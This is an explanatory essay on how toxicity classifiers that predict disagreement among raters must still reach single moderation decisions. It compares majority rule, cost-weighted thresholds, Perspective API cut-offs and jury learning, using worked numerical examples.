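# Whose judgement prevails when a model trained on disagreement must give one answer

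## Why a model that represents many viewpoints must still choose

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform keeps and which it removes. Large platforms leave much of this to classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic", because human moderators could not keep up with the volume. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) reports that, by Facebook's own count, its models took down 27 million pieces of hate speech in the last three months of 2020, 97 percent of them before any user had flagged them.

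A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and those people often disagree on questions like toxicity. Developers have usually settled the disagreement before training by giving each example the label that most people chose. Some newer models keep the disagreement and predict how different people would judge the same post. These predictions give a platform better information about its users, but the platform still has to remove the post or leave it up, so it needs a rule for whose predicted judgement counts.

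### From several opinions to one label

A rater, called an annotator in most papers, is a person who labels examples for training or testing a model. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure, in which a developer pays several raters to label each example, takes the majority's answer as the "ground truth", and trains the classifier to reproduce that answer.

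The dataset behind several of the models in later sections comes from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, published in 2021 by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues. It contains ratings of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a scale from 0 (not at all toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). They came from a pool of 17,280 US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Raters disagreed about a comment that called another user a weirdo who made memes all day "like a little lunatic". Two scored it 3 (very toxic), and the others scored it 2 (moderately toxic), 1 (slightly toxic) and 0.

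Suppose a developer needs a yes or a no from those five scores. If any score of 1 or more counts as toxic, the vote is four to one and the comment goes into the training data as toxic. If only "very toxic" or above counts, the vote is three to two against and the same comment goes in as not toxic. Either way, the classifier learns from a single label that doesn't record the disagreement.

Such disagreement is common in the data. All five raters gave the same score on only 15% of the comments. When Gordon and colleagues made the scores binary, counting 1 or more as toxic, raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. That figure would probably be lower for everyday comments, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately took more comments from the range where raters in a pilot study had agreed least. Raters who found a comment toxic also didn't always want it removed. The same survey asked separately whether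 each comment should be allowed online, and 30% of participants would never have removed anything, including some who had rated a comment extremely toxic.

Majority vote makes sense for a question such as whether a photograph contains a cat, because there is an answer, most people can see it, and a careless rater gets outvoted. It makes less sense when the dissenter may have understood the example better than the others. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that a rater from the community a post concerns may know context that the other raters lack. If so, her label differs from the majority's for a good reason, but the vote discards it just as it would discard a mistake.

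Small panels make the problem worse because they can misrepresent the population they are drawn from. Kumar and colleagues settled on five raters per comment after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. After five ratings, 78% of the comments were within 10% of their ten-person average, and extra raters added little. Five was a reasonable compromise on cost, but it left roughly a fifth of the comments outside that range. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* reports that capturing the range of human opinion often takes more than ten raters per item. If 40% of a population would call a comment toxic, a random panel of five will still return a toxic majority about 32% of the time. If a group makes up a tenth of the pool, 59% of such panels will include nobody from it.

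### What a disagreement-aware model predicts instead

A disagreement-aware model predicts how judgements vary among raters, groups or individuals, instead of the single label an ordinary classifier predicts. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works in this area and sorts the methods by whether they predict the traditional consensus label or one of three alternatives.

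The model might predict a distribution of raters' answers, for example that 60% will call a comment toxic, 30% will not and 10% will be unsure. The developer trains it on the proportion of raters who gave each answer instead of on a single correct label, and penalises it for the distance between its predicted proportions and the real ones. The output shows how much the raters disagree, but not who is on which side.

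A model can predict separately how each group of raters, such as women and men or religious and non-religious people, would judge a post. How useful this is depends on how well group membership predicts raters' judgements, and the evidence on that is mixed. Fleisig and colleagues cite work on hate speech in which race helped to predict disagreement but gender and education did not. People's social media habits, and whether they considered toxic content a problem, helped a great deal.

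Some models predict how each rater would label a text. One design has a shared component that processes the text and a separate output for every rater. Another represents each rater as a list of numbers, learned from that person's past labels, and combines it with a similar list for the text. The second design works better when there are thousands of raters who have each labelled only a handful of examples. The jury model of Gordon and colleagues uses this design.

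Predictions for individual raters are the most flexible of these outputs, because a developer can combine them into group figures or an overall distribution but cannot recover them from a distribution. They are also the hardest to learn, since the model has few examples from each rater.

If raters are asked whether a post should come down, all three outputs can yield a predicted share, meaning the fraction of a stated population expected to call for removal. That share may differ between a platform's users, a country's adults and the members of one online community, even for the same post. A model that predicts only an overall distribution can give the share only for the population its raters came from.

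### Predicting a judgement and acting on it

Predicting users' judgements is a separate step from acting on them. If a model predicts that 35% of users would remove a post, a researcher can test the prediction by asking a sample of users. Deciding whether to remove the post also requires a decision rule, a procedure that turns predicted judgements into one action. Asking more users what they think of the post will not supply that rule, so someone has to decide how much weight to give the 35%.

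*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that someone must still choose even when a model reproduces the distribution of opinion perfectly. YouTube must decide whether a video earns advertising money, and a comment platform must decide whether a comment stays. If the software outputs only a distribution, the human moderator who reads it makes the choice by some rule of her own. Fleisig and colleagues note that models of diverse opinion typically produce a single output anyway, and that researchers have few ways to judge that output except by its similarity to the old majority label.

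A decision about removal also applies to every reader, both those who value the post and those it hurts. Platforms can take milder measures, such as adding a warning label or lowering the post's ranking, but each is still a single action on the post, and people can disagree about it in the same way.

Personal filters are the exception. A platform can hide a post from one reader without changing what anyone else sees, so it needs to predict only that reader's judgement. When Kumar and colleagues set the cut-off of an existing toxicity classifier separately for each person, its accuracy rose by 86% on average. But a filter doesn't settle whether the platform should carry the post at all. When participants in the survey said they would not want to see a comment, 70% of the time they also said it should not be allowed online.

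### What one decision costs in measured accuracy

In 2021, Gordon and colleagues tried to measure how much disagreement remains after a single decision, using ROC AUC, a common score for classifiers. A classifier gives every comment a toxicity score, and ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen comment labelled "toxic" has a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen comment labelled "not toxic". Guessing gives a ROC AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The best published model reached 0.95 on a well-known toxicity dataset from Google's Jigsaw unit, which is separate from the Kumar data and contains 1.8 million comments, each rated by four to ten people. That result made the problem look nearly solved.

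That score compares the classifier with majority labels only. The researchers also wanted to compare it with each rater's own view, but first they had to correct for raters' mistakes. They estimated how often these occurred from raters who had labelled the same comment twice. If a rater departs from her usual answer with probability p, two of her answers will differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p), so p can be calculated from the observed rate of self-contradiction, r. For one band of closely divided comments, raters contradicted themselves on 29.1% of repeats, which puts p at 17.6%. The researchers removed the expected errors from the labels, drew ten of the remaining labels for each comment, and scored the classifier against all ten.

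They then tested an ideal classifier that always gives the majority's answer. It gets 1.0 against majority labels by construction, but it scored 0.73 against individual raters, which is the most any model could achieve once minority labels count. The other famous figure, 0.95, is the best published model's score on the usual test, so the two figures belong to different classifiers. A real classifier they tested scored 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against individual raters, so better engineering could have raised the second score very little.

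The ideal classifier's maximum score depends on how one estimates raters' accidental errors. A second method put it at 0.81, and counting every raw label as a sincere opinion put it at 0.70. Disagreement limits the score under every method, but it has almost no effect on a task with clear answers. When the task was to decide which sense of a word a sentence uses, the ideal classifier agreed with 99.7% of individual labels. On toxicity, it caught only 49% of the "toxic" labels that individual raters gave, since many of those came from people whom the rest of the panel outvoted. Mitchell Gordon, the lead researcher, told Stanford HAI that some people will be unhappy with any decision, and that designers can at least think about which people.

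### Not every disagreement is a difference of view

Some of the remaining dissent has causes other than a clash of values. Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the text (ambiguity, missing context), the task (vague instructions, an awkward scale) and the raters, who bring different experiences but also get tired. They cite a study of four language tasks in which raters answered inconsistently about 25% of the time.

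Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, went through disagreements by hand to separate the kinds. Their dataset consists of Reddit comments with the surrounding conversation. Three raters answered a series of questions about each comment in the test set: whether it might be toxic and, if so, what it implied and about whom. For a subset of comments, the raters then looked at one another's answers, corrected their own, and sorted the disagreements into five categories:

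- error, where at least one rater had made a mistake;
- orthogonal, where the answers differed but were all correct, for instance because a comment insulted two targets and each rater had named one;
- conditional, where the disagreement merely followed from an earlier one;
- subjective, where raters read the comment differently and accepted each other's reading as valid;
- disjunct, for whatever fitted none of these, usually because a rater rejected another's reading outright.

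The three raters answered a question about what kind of thing each comment implied about its target, such as bad behaviour or a bad quality. Excluding conditional cases, they gave the same answer on 38% of comments. Their answers differed because of error on 11%, differed but were all correct on 23%, differed subjectively on 15%, and involved a disjunct disagreement on 13%. Most of the apparent conflict on that question therefore came from errors or from answers that were all correct.

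The sample was small, though. It included only 47 of the 499 English comments, all ones where the raters had already agreed on the opening questions, including whether the comment might be toxic. The percentages describe disagreement about what a toxic comment means, and can't be used to measure disagreement about whether a comment is toxic or should be removed. Still, a model that learns from raw labels also learns the raters' slips and misreadings, so a predicted share of 40% may include people who would change their minds after rereading the comment.

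### Two invented posts

A model must still choose even without any of that noise, as the following two posts, with invented numbers, illustrate. Both concern group G, which makes up 10% of a platform's population. Post B uses a reclaimed slur, an insult that members of the group have taken up for their own use. Suppose that every opinion is considered and sincere, and that a model predicts all of them correctly.

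| Would remove the post | Group G (10%) | Everyone else (90%) | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 80% | 30% | 35% |
| Post B | 20% | 60% | 56% |

The last column is a weighted average. For post A, G contributes 0.10 × 80 = 8 points and the others contribute 0.90 × 30 = 27 points, for a total of 35%. For post B, the total is 2 + 54 = 56%.

The majority would keep post A and remove post B, but on each post most of G would make the opposite choice.

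## Majority rule and other thresholds on the predicted share

Majority rule disappoints most of group G on both posts, but it has a good defence because it counts each person's judgement once and favours neither removing posts nor keeping them. May's *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952) proves that no other rule for choosing between two options does both while also responding in the right direction when people change their minds.

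### May's theorem

Hansen (2009), in slides of the same title, gives the set-up. Each person prefers option x (a vote of 1), prefers option y (−1) or is indifferent (0). A group decision function takes everyone's votes and returns 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means a tie. Simple majority decision returns 1 if more people prefer x, −1 if more people prefer y, and 0 if the numbers are equal. May showed that it is the only function that meets four conditions:

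- decisiveness: every combination of votes produces exactly one result, with a tie counting as a result;
- anonymity: if two people exchange votes, the result stays the same;
- neutrality: if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too;
- positive responsiveness: if x is winning or tied and one person shifts towards x, then x wins.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of people on each side can affect the result. Suppose equal numbers want a post removed and kept. If everyone reverses their vote, the numbers don't change, so the result can't either. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, and only a tie is its own reverse, so equal numbers must produce a tie. If one indifferent person then switches to favouring removal, positive responsiveness makes removal win, and each further shift toward removal keeps it winning. The same argument applies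 to keeping the post.

A platform that departs from majority rule therefore gives up at least one of these conditions, and its users can ask which one and why. Giving group G extra weight violates anonymity, and requiring 60% to object before a post comes down violates neutrality.

Majority rule also overrules the fewest people in each decision. Keeping post A goes against the wishes of 35% of the population, and removing it would go against those of 65%. If everyone cares about the post equally, that is a strong reason to keep it.

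The theorem covers two options, and platforms often have more. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006) argues that May's conditions stay compelling with many options, where they support plurality rule, under which each person names one option and the most popular wins. Suppose 40% of users would leave a post alone, 35% would add a warning label and 25% would remove it. Under plurality rule the post is left alone, although 60% of users wanted the platform to act. If the platform had first asked whether to act, the answer would have been yes, so with three options, whoever frames the question has some control over the answer.

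### The group that keeps losing

Members of G might accept losing on post A if they could expect to win on other posts, but they may lose on nearly every post that concerns them. Political theorists call such a group a permanent or persistent minority. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh grants that majority rule serves equality when equality is defined by a set of formal conditions. He argues, however, that defenders of majority rule overlook the power of numbers, and so cannot explain the inequality that persistent minorities face. Each member of G has one vote, like everyone else, but the other 90% can outvote G whenever most of them agree.

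The usual reply is that people who lose one vote may win others. This works if the winning side changes from post to post, but G can rarely change a result because everyone else must be almost evenly divided. If all of G wants a post removed, the total passes 50% once 44.4% of everyone else agrees. If nobody in G wants it removed, the figure for everyone else must reach 55.6%. Outside that range, even a unanimous G makes no difference. When G divides 80 to 20, as on posts A and B, the range shrinks to 46.7% to 53.3%.

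People in G can still get the outcome they want without affecting it, because most others want it too. Suppose that 5% of the platform's posts resemble A and B, and that on all other posts 70% of people in every group get the outcome they prefer. On posts like A and B, only 20% of G does, against an average of 65% of everyone else. Across all posts, members of G get their preferred outcome 67.5% of the time and everyone else 69.8%. The reply succeeds by that count only because the average nearly hides the gap of 45 percentage points on the posts about G. Winning votes about film spoilers also does little to make up for losing votes about abuse.

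Minorities in real elections have other ways to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the right to vote in 1965. Voters can organise, bargain with a party that needs them, or persuade their neighbours, but predicted raters can't, because a model predicts their judgements one at a time and a program adds them up. The reply is therefore weaker for a platform than for a legislature.

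Kumar and colleagues provide some evidence on how far real groups behave like G. They estimated how a participant's traits affect the odds of calling a random comment at least "moderately toxic", with other traits equal. The odds for LGBTQ+ participants were 1.64 times those for other participants. If 30% of otherwise similar people would call a comment toxic, about 41% of LGBTQ+ people would. For racial and ethnic minorities the ratio was 1.13, which would mean 33% rather than 30%. Neither group looks like a bloc that loses every vote. But these estimates average over comments on every subject, while the permanent-minority objection concerns posts about the group itself, on which opinions may divide much more sharply.

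### A threshold set by the costs of error

May's conditions don't account for the consequences of a decision. A platform may believe that leaving up a threat does more damage than deleting a harmless joke, and set its threshold accordingly. Let C_wrong be the harm from removing a post wrongly and C_miss the harm from leaving up a post that should be removed. Suppose for now that s is the probability that a post should be removed.

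Removing the post is a mistake with probability 1 − s, so removal costs (1 − s) × C_wrong on average. Keeping it is a mistake with probability s, so keeping it costs s × C_miss. Removal is the cheaper action when

s × C_miss > (1 − s) × C_wrong,

which rearranges to

s > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, which is majority rule. If a miss is three times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4, and the platform removes both posts.

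| Cost of a miss, relative to a wrongful removal | Threshold | Post A (35%) | Post B (56%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3/4 | Keep | Keep |
| The same | 1/2 | Keep | Remove |
| Twice | 1/3 | Remove | Remove |
| Three times | 1/4 | Remove | Remove |

The decision on post A changes from keeping it to removing it when a miss is considered about 1.86 times as bad as a wrongful removal. The post would therefore come down at an estimate of 2 but stay up at 1.7, and few platforms could defend choosing 2 over 1.7.

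The derivation treated s as a probability, but a predicted share isn't one. Suppose a platform bans threats. Each post either is a threat or isn't, and s is the probability that it is. Of 100 posts with s = 0.35, about 35 break the rule. Removing all of them causes 65 wrongful removals, and keeping all of them causes 35 misses. If a miss is three times as bad as a wrongful removal, removing them does 65 units of harm and keeping them does 105, so removal is better. More evidence, such as the conversation around each post, would push s towards 0 or 1 and leave fewer mistakes of either kind.

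Now let s be the share of people who object. Out of 100 users, 35 want post A gone and 65 want it kept. None of the 100 is mistaken, and further evidence will only make the figure of 35 more precise. The arithmetic is the same as before, but C_miss is now the burden on each person who objects to a post that stays, and C_wrong is the burden on each person who loses a post they wanted. The platform picks the option with the smaller total burden. If C_miss is three times C_wrong, one person's objection outweighs the wishes of two others who would keep the post. No record of past errors can confirm that ratio, because it is a moral judgement about how to weigh people against one another.

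The share of raters who say yes is easy to confuse with the probability that yes is correct, because the same raters can supply both numbers. Suppose raters answer whether a post is a threat, each is right 70% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and threats and harmless posts are equally common. If two out of five raters say yes, the probability that the post is a threat is 30%. If 40 out of 100 say yes, the share is still 40%, but the probability falls to about one in 23 million, because so many fairly reliable raters would hardly ever be wrong together. Real raters share blind spots, so the second probability is far too low, but a platform still can't put a share into the formula and treat the result as a rule for minimising errors.

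The difference also affects whether human review helps. If the two mistakes cost the same, and a moderator can establish the truth for a fifth of that cost, the platform should send her every post with a probability between 20% and 80%. But if s is the share of people who object, there is no truth for her to establish, and her review only adds one more opinion.

On either meaning of s, a threshold other than 1/2 gives up neutrality. At 1/4, 26% of people can get a post removed against the wishes of the other 74%, but the same share could not get a post kept. The rule is still anonymous, because it doesn't matter whose votes they are. Giving up neutrality may be reasonable, since removing a post and keeping it are different acts, and a platform might want a presumption in favour of speech or of people who would otherwise stop posting. It then has to argue for that presumption, because it can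 no longer defend the rule as treating both options alike.

### Where a scale becomes a yes or a no

A predicted share requires a yes or a no from each rater. When raters answer on a scale, the developer has to choose which ratings count as a yes, and that choice can affect the outcome more than the threshold the platform announces.

Kumar and colleagues summarise the five scores for each comment by their median, the middle score when the five are ranked. The median is at least "slightly toxic" exactly when three or more raters chose "slightly toxic" or worse, so applying any cutoff to the median is the same as taking a majority vote at that cutoff. By this measure, 53% of the comments were not at all toxic, 39% were slightly or moderately toxic, and 8% were very or extremely toxic. A majority vote on the same scores therefore labels 47% of the comments toxic if the developer sets the cutoff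 at "slightly toxic", but only 8% if the cutoff is "very toxic".

The researchers also tried using the highest of the five scores instead of the median. This sets a much lower threshold on the share, since one objector in five is enough. They decided against it because a single outlier often determined the result. A platform worried about missing harms might have preferred it.

They usually put the cut at "moderately toxic", while Gordon and colleagues, working with the same ratings, put it one step lower, at "slightly toxic". Neither cut was based on asking raters when a comment should be removed, and the survey's separate answers about removal suggest that "slightly toxic" is far too low a threshold for removing comments. Participants personally did not want to see a comment in 37% of the cases where they had rated it at least slightly toxic. In about 70% of such refusals, they also wanted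 the comment kept off platforms altogether, so only around a quarter of these ratings would have been votes for removal.

A scale from 1 to 5 has the same four possible cuts. But because 3 is the middle number, a developer can mistake it for a neutral answer even if the instructions told raters that it meant "moderately toxic". The developer's choice then affects every share predicted by a model trained on the resulting labels, and a moderator who sees "35% would call this toxic" has no way to notice it.

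### Perspective and the thresholds people put on it

For most of the past decade, the best-known thresholds in this field were cut-offs on the scores of Perspective, a free toxicity classifier that Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scored short texts from 0 to 1. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic comments* describes Jigsaw's rater data as a way to train models that predict the probability that an individual will find a comment toxic. A reader could naturally take a score of 0.7 as a forecast that seven in ten people would find the comment toxic.

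According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a Perspective score does not correspond to how common toxicity is, how severe it is, or how many raters agree. Jigsaw normalised the score on a dataset that was half toxic, which is unlike any real platform. If a score of 0.7 is an accurate probability when half of all comments are toxic, the same score means a probability of only about 11% when one comment in twenty is toxic, because the odds shrink by a factor of 19. A platform that arrived at a threshold of 1/4 by weighing its possible errors therefore could not just set Perspective's threshold to 0.25.

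In practice, users chose their cut-offs more loosely. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, found that researchers picked values such as 0.7 study by study and often did not report them. Jigsaw offered guidance, but had checked it only for particular datasets and tasks. Elsewhere, software defaults set the cut-off. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes a default of 0.8 in Talk, its commenting software for websites. Above that score, Talk warned the commenter and offered a chance to revise. If the revised version still scored too high, Talk held it for a moderator. When a site kept the default, the software's developer decided which comments needed checking, although a moderator still made the final decision.

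In 2021, Kumar and colleagues compared Perspective's toxicity scores with their participants' ratings. Their introduction reports that only half of participants agreed when Perspective rated content 90% likely to be toxic, but the underlying figure is a share of comments rather than of participants. Of the comments that scored between 0.9 and 1.0, 51% had a median rating of "moderately toxic" or worse, as did 37% of those between 0.8 and 0.9. Agreement would have been higher if the researchers had set the cutoff at "slightly toxic". The comparison still exposed faults in Perspective, which gave 0.83 to "holy shit, you are perfect!", a comment all five raters found harmless. Profanity accounted for 82% of the worst cases in which it scored a comment too high, and attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people accounted for 39% of the worst cases in which it scored one too low.

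The researchers then tested a separate threshold for each person. Using a record of which of 20 comments each participant personally wanted to see, they looked for the Perspective threshold that best separated wanted from unwanted comments. Accuracy was 0.37 with one threshold for everybody and averaged 0.68 with individual thresholds. This rise of 31 percentage points is the 86% relative improvement.

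The gain from personal thresholds may be smaller in practice. Flipping a coin would have an accuracy of 0.50, so the common threshold was a very low starting point. The researchers had chosen it to maximise the F1 score, which balances catching unwanted comments against flagging wanted ones, rather than accuracy. They also describe no separate set of comments for testing the personal thresholds, and a threshold fitted to 20 ratings will look better on those 20 than on the next 20. For 21.6% of participants, the best threshold was zero, which flags everything. Participants who wanted to hide nothing got a threshold of 1.0, and at either extreme the classifier no longer distinguishes between comments.

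Thresholds for demographic groups improved accuracy much less than thresholds for individuals. The gain is given as 22% in the introduction, but the detailed results range from zero to 20.6%, apart from a small loss for race. Thresholds by age helped most, raising accuracy to 0.44, while thresholds by political attitude or LGBTQ+ status made no difference. If tuning by group helps so much less than tuning by person, people within these groups must differ a great deal in how much they tolerate. A platform that set one threshold for women and another for men would still impose a compromise on the members of each group.

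Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no help with moving to a replacement. The 2021 comparison already could not be repeated exactly, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of prompts for language models, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Anyone who kept the same cut-off would have applied a much more permissive rule without deciding to.

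Hartmann and colleagues want any successor's score to reflect how much people agree, which is close to asking for a predicted share. Some newer moderation models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, instead take a written policy as part of their input. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, this lets whoever writes the policy define toxicity. A clear policy at least makes that definition visible, but it still leaves open how many people must think a post breaks it.

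### What majority vote did to disputed posts in HateXplain

The thresholds discussed so far apply after raters have answered, but raters also set their own when they choose between labels such as "offensive" and "hateful". Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied this in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three raters labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts.

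Raters split only between "hateful" and "offensive" on 405 (42.6%) of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, which the paper describes as a concentration of disagreement at that boundary. "Offensive" was indeed the most disputed category, with raters disagreeing on 67.9% of posts, compared with 50.5% for hate speech and 35.5% for normal posts. But in the other 57.4% of disputes, at least one rater thought the post was normal, so most disputes were partly about whether anything was wrong with the post.

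Whether the 405 posts pose a problem depends on the platform's policy. If it removes hate speech but allows offensive posts, the raters disagree about whether to remove each of the 405. If it removes both, all three raters have in effect voted for removal. The three labels work like a short scale, and moving the threshold for removal can create or eliminate a disagreement.

The raters seem to have been looking at the same evidence. HateXplain records which words each rater highlighted as the reason for a label. For pairs of raters who split between "hateful" and "offensive", the researchers divided the number of words both raters highlighted by the number highlighted by at least one of them. The result was above one half for 58.2% of pairs, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This is consistent with the raters understanding the post the same way but disagreeing about how bad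 it was. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't rule out carelessness, because with three raters a two-to-one split may come from one person misreading the post.

The researchers first trained a classifier on the majority labels, using BERT, an older language model that takes little compute to adapt. It was right on 80.1% of the posts where raters had agreed and 57.9% of those where they had disagreed, for an overall accuracy of 69.1%. It was also overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.71 when it misclassified posts on the hateful/offensive boundary. The paper's text also says that about 70% of predictions on disputed posts matched the majority, which is hard to reconcile with the 57.9%.

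Keeping the disagreement in the training data did not raise the score. A second model, trained on the proportion of raters who chose each label, was right on 57.7% of disputed posts. A third, which learned a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged them, was right on 54.5% of disputed posts and only 24.5% of those labelled "offensive", though it was less confident in its boundary errors (0.495). The researchers conclude that no change to the model can fix the problem, and that it must be addressed earlier, when people design the labelling task.

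That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. The experiment scored all three models against majority labels, so a model would have lost marks for correctly predicting a dissenter's view. Averaging the 106 outputs also merges the dissenters back into a consensus, as the researchers acknowledge. And even a model that always named the population's preferred answer would score badly on disputed posts. Suppose a fraction p of the population would call a post hateful and the rest, q = 1 − p, would call it offensive. A panel of three splits two to one for "hateful" with probability 3p²q, and two to one for "offensive" with probability 3pq². The ratio between these is p to q, so if 60% of people would say "hateful", only 60% of split panels will have "hateful" as the majority label. The model would then match the label 60% of the time, which is close to what the first two models achieved,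 so their low scores may be due more to the use of three-person panels than to the models.

For the labelling task, Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the two categories with a graded scale of harm, say from 1 to 5, and predict that raters would then disagree less at the boundary. Xu and Jurgens, however, cite evidence that finer scales produce more variation than yes-or-no labels. A graded scale would preserve more information about how harmful each rater thought a post was, but a platform that removes posts would still have to choose the score at which removal starts.

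### The same share from different people

Better scales and better estimates of the harm from wrong decisions would make a threshold easier to defend, but no threshold can remove post A and keep post B, as most members of G want. Post B has the higher predicted share, so any threshold low enough to remove A also removes B. A threshold can only keep both posts, remove both, or remove only B, which is the outcome most members of G want least.

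Post C is a crude joke about no group in particular, which 35% of G and 35% of everyone else would remove. It has the same predicted share as post A. But four-fifths of the people post A is about would remove it, while the objectors to C are spread evenly through the population. Every threshold on the overall share must treat the two posts alike, because anonymity rules out distinctions based on who objects.

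## Composing a jury of predicted raters

A platform can treat posts A and C differently only if its rule depends on who objects. In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed such an approach, jury learning, in which the platform decides which kinds of people will judge a post and how many of each. They think the person who builds a classifier should choose openly whose view prevails, since no classifier can satisfy everyone.

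The developer of an ordinary classifier makes the same choice, but may not notice it. In the Kumar dataset, 74% of the raters of an average comment were White, so White raters largely determined the majority labels. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) call the result of such practices "engineered homogenization" and warn that it can harm marginalised groups in particular.

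A forum for LGBTQ+ people could pay for a new dataset labelled mostly by LGBTQ+ raters. But large datasets are expensive, and the forum's moderators might not know that the raters behind the existing labels disagreed. Jury learning can produce many different classifiers from one dataset, as long as the dataset records each rater's labels and characteristics.

### Predicting one rater's score

The model must predict how a particular person would score a comment that nobody in the dataset has scored. The researchers adapted a recommender system, software that solves a similar problem, such as predicting which films a subscriber will like. A film service can usually draw on what other viewers thought of the film, but a new comment has no scores, so the model has to rely on how the person scored similar comments.

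The model represents comments and raters by lists of numbers called embeddings, which come in three kinds.

- The content embedding represents the comment's text. It comes from BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets.
- Group embeddings represent a rater's recorded characteristics, such as race or political affiliation. They let the model learn from everyone who shares a characteristic, which helps because most raters scored only about 20 comments.
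- The rater embedding represents one individual and captures how she differs from other people with the same characteristics.

The model joins these lists and passes them to a Deep & Cross Network, a design for large recommender systems. One part of the network combines features explicitly so that, for example, a comment's subject can matter more for a religious rater. Another part picks up less regular patterns. The network outputs a predicted score from 0 to 4 for that rater and comment.

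The researchers trained all the parts together to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual scores. After two passes through the data, they froze the language model, because such models soon start to memorise their examples, and trained the rest for eight more. On new comments, the predictions of individual raters' scores were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier.

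### From twelve seats to a verdict

The platform then specifies the jury, which has twelve seats by default, as in American courts. It can reserve each seat for someone with one or more chosen characteristics, or for a particular rater. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) describes a hypothetical parents' forum whose moderator wants half the jurors to be women and eight to be parents, with a mix of races, religions and levels of education.

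For each seat, the system picks a matching rater at random and predicts her score. It averages the twelve scores, then repeats the draw until it has 100 juries with the same composition. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages, and the researchers count a comment as toxic if that median is at least 1 ("slightly toxic"). If jurors give a yes or no instead of a score, each jury decides by majority vote and the verdict is the median jury's decision.

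Taking the median limits the error when the model badly misjudges a few raters, because a few unusual juries can't move the middle of the ranking far. It gives much less protection when the model errs in the same direction for most raters.

The system also reports how much the juries differ, for instance that 85% of them called a comment toxic and 15% did not. Gordon and colleagues present this as a measure of uncertainty, but it covers only the variation that comes from which jurors are drawn. If the model underestimates how strongly women object to a comment, that error will affect every jury with women on it, and 100 juries may agree closely on the wrong answer. Drawing more juries also adds no information about a small group. The researchers' test data included 54 Hispanic conservative men, and every jury with seats for such men would draw on the same 54 people.

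For each juror, a moderator can look up the juror's past labels, the model's error rate for that juror, and how the juror's predicted score compares with those for the rest of the group. This is meant to stop moderators from treating one Black woman's predicted score as the view of Black women in general. The interface also prevents moderators from including a group on the jury if the dataset contains too few of its members.

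### Seats that depend on the topic

A platform might want different jurors for different posts. In an example from the paper, the founder of a news-sharing site and some of its users agree to reserve four of the twelve seats for whichever group a news category concerns. For a post in the women's rights category, those four seats go to women, and the other eight seats stay the same.

The jury's makeup therefore depends on how the program identifies the topic. The paper's sample code keeps six jurors fixed and chooses the other six by hashtag. It adds six women if a tweet contains #metoo, and otherwise six Black jurors if it contains #blm. A tweet with both tags gets the six women and no extra Black jurors, because the program stops at the first match. A misogynistic tweet with neither tag goes to whatever the default jury is. The researchers suggest that software for grouping texts by subject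 might do better, but its mistakes would also change who judges the post.

Some posts concern two groups that are at odds, such as a religious community and LGBTQ+ people. The software can detect that a post concerns both groups, but someone still has to decide how to divide the jury seats between them.

### Posts A and B before the jury

Suppose a platform removes a post only if more than half of twelve predicted jurors vote to remove it, and 80% of group G and 30% of everyone else favour removal. If G gets six seats, the expected number of votes to remove is 6 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.3 = 6.6, or 55% of the jury. If G gets four, the number is 4 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.3 = 5.6, or 47%, and the post stays.

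| Seats for G | Post A: expected vote to remove | Post A: verdict | Post B: expected vote to remove | Post B: verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | Keep | 57% | Remove |
| 4 | 47% | Keep | 47% | Keep |
| 5 | 51% | Keep (tie) | 43% | Keep |
| 6 | 55% | Remove | 40% | Keep |

One seat in twelve is close to G's share of the population and gives the same verdicts as a majority vote. If G has six seats, the jury removes post A and keeps post B, as most of G wants. No threshold on the overall share could achieve this. Post C stays up under every composition because only 35% of each group would remove it.

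Individual juries vary a lot around the expected vote. With six seats for G and independent votes, about 53% of juries have a majority for removing post A, about 25% are tied, and the rest have a majority for keeping it. The median jury therefore votes seven to five for removal, but 53% is only just over half. If the platform samples 100 juries, the median will be a tie about one time in four, so the same post could come down on one run and stay up on the next. Sampling 1,000 juries reduces the chance of a tied median to under 4%.

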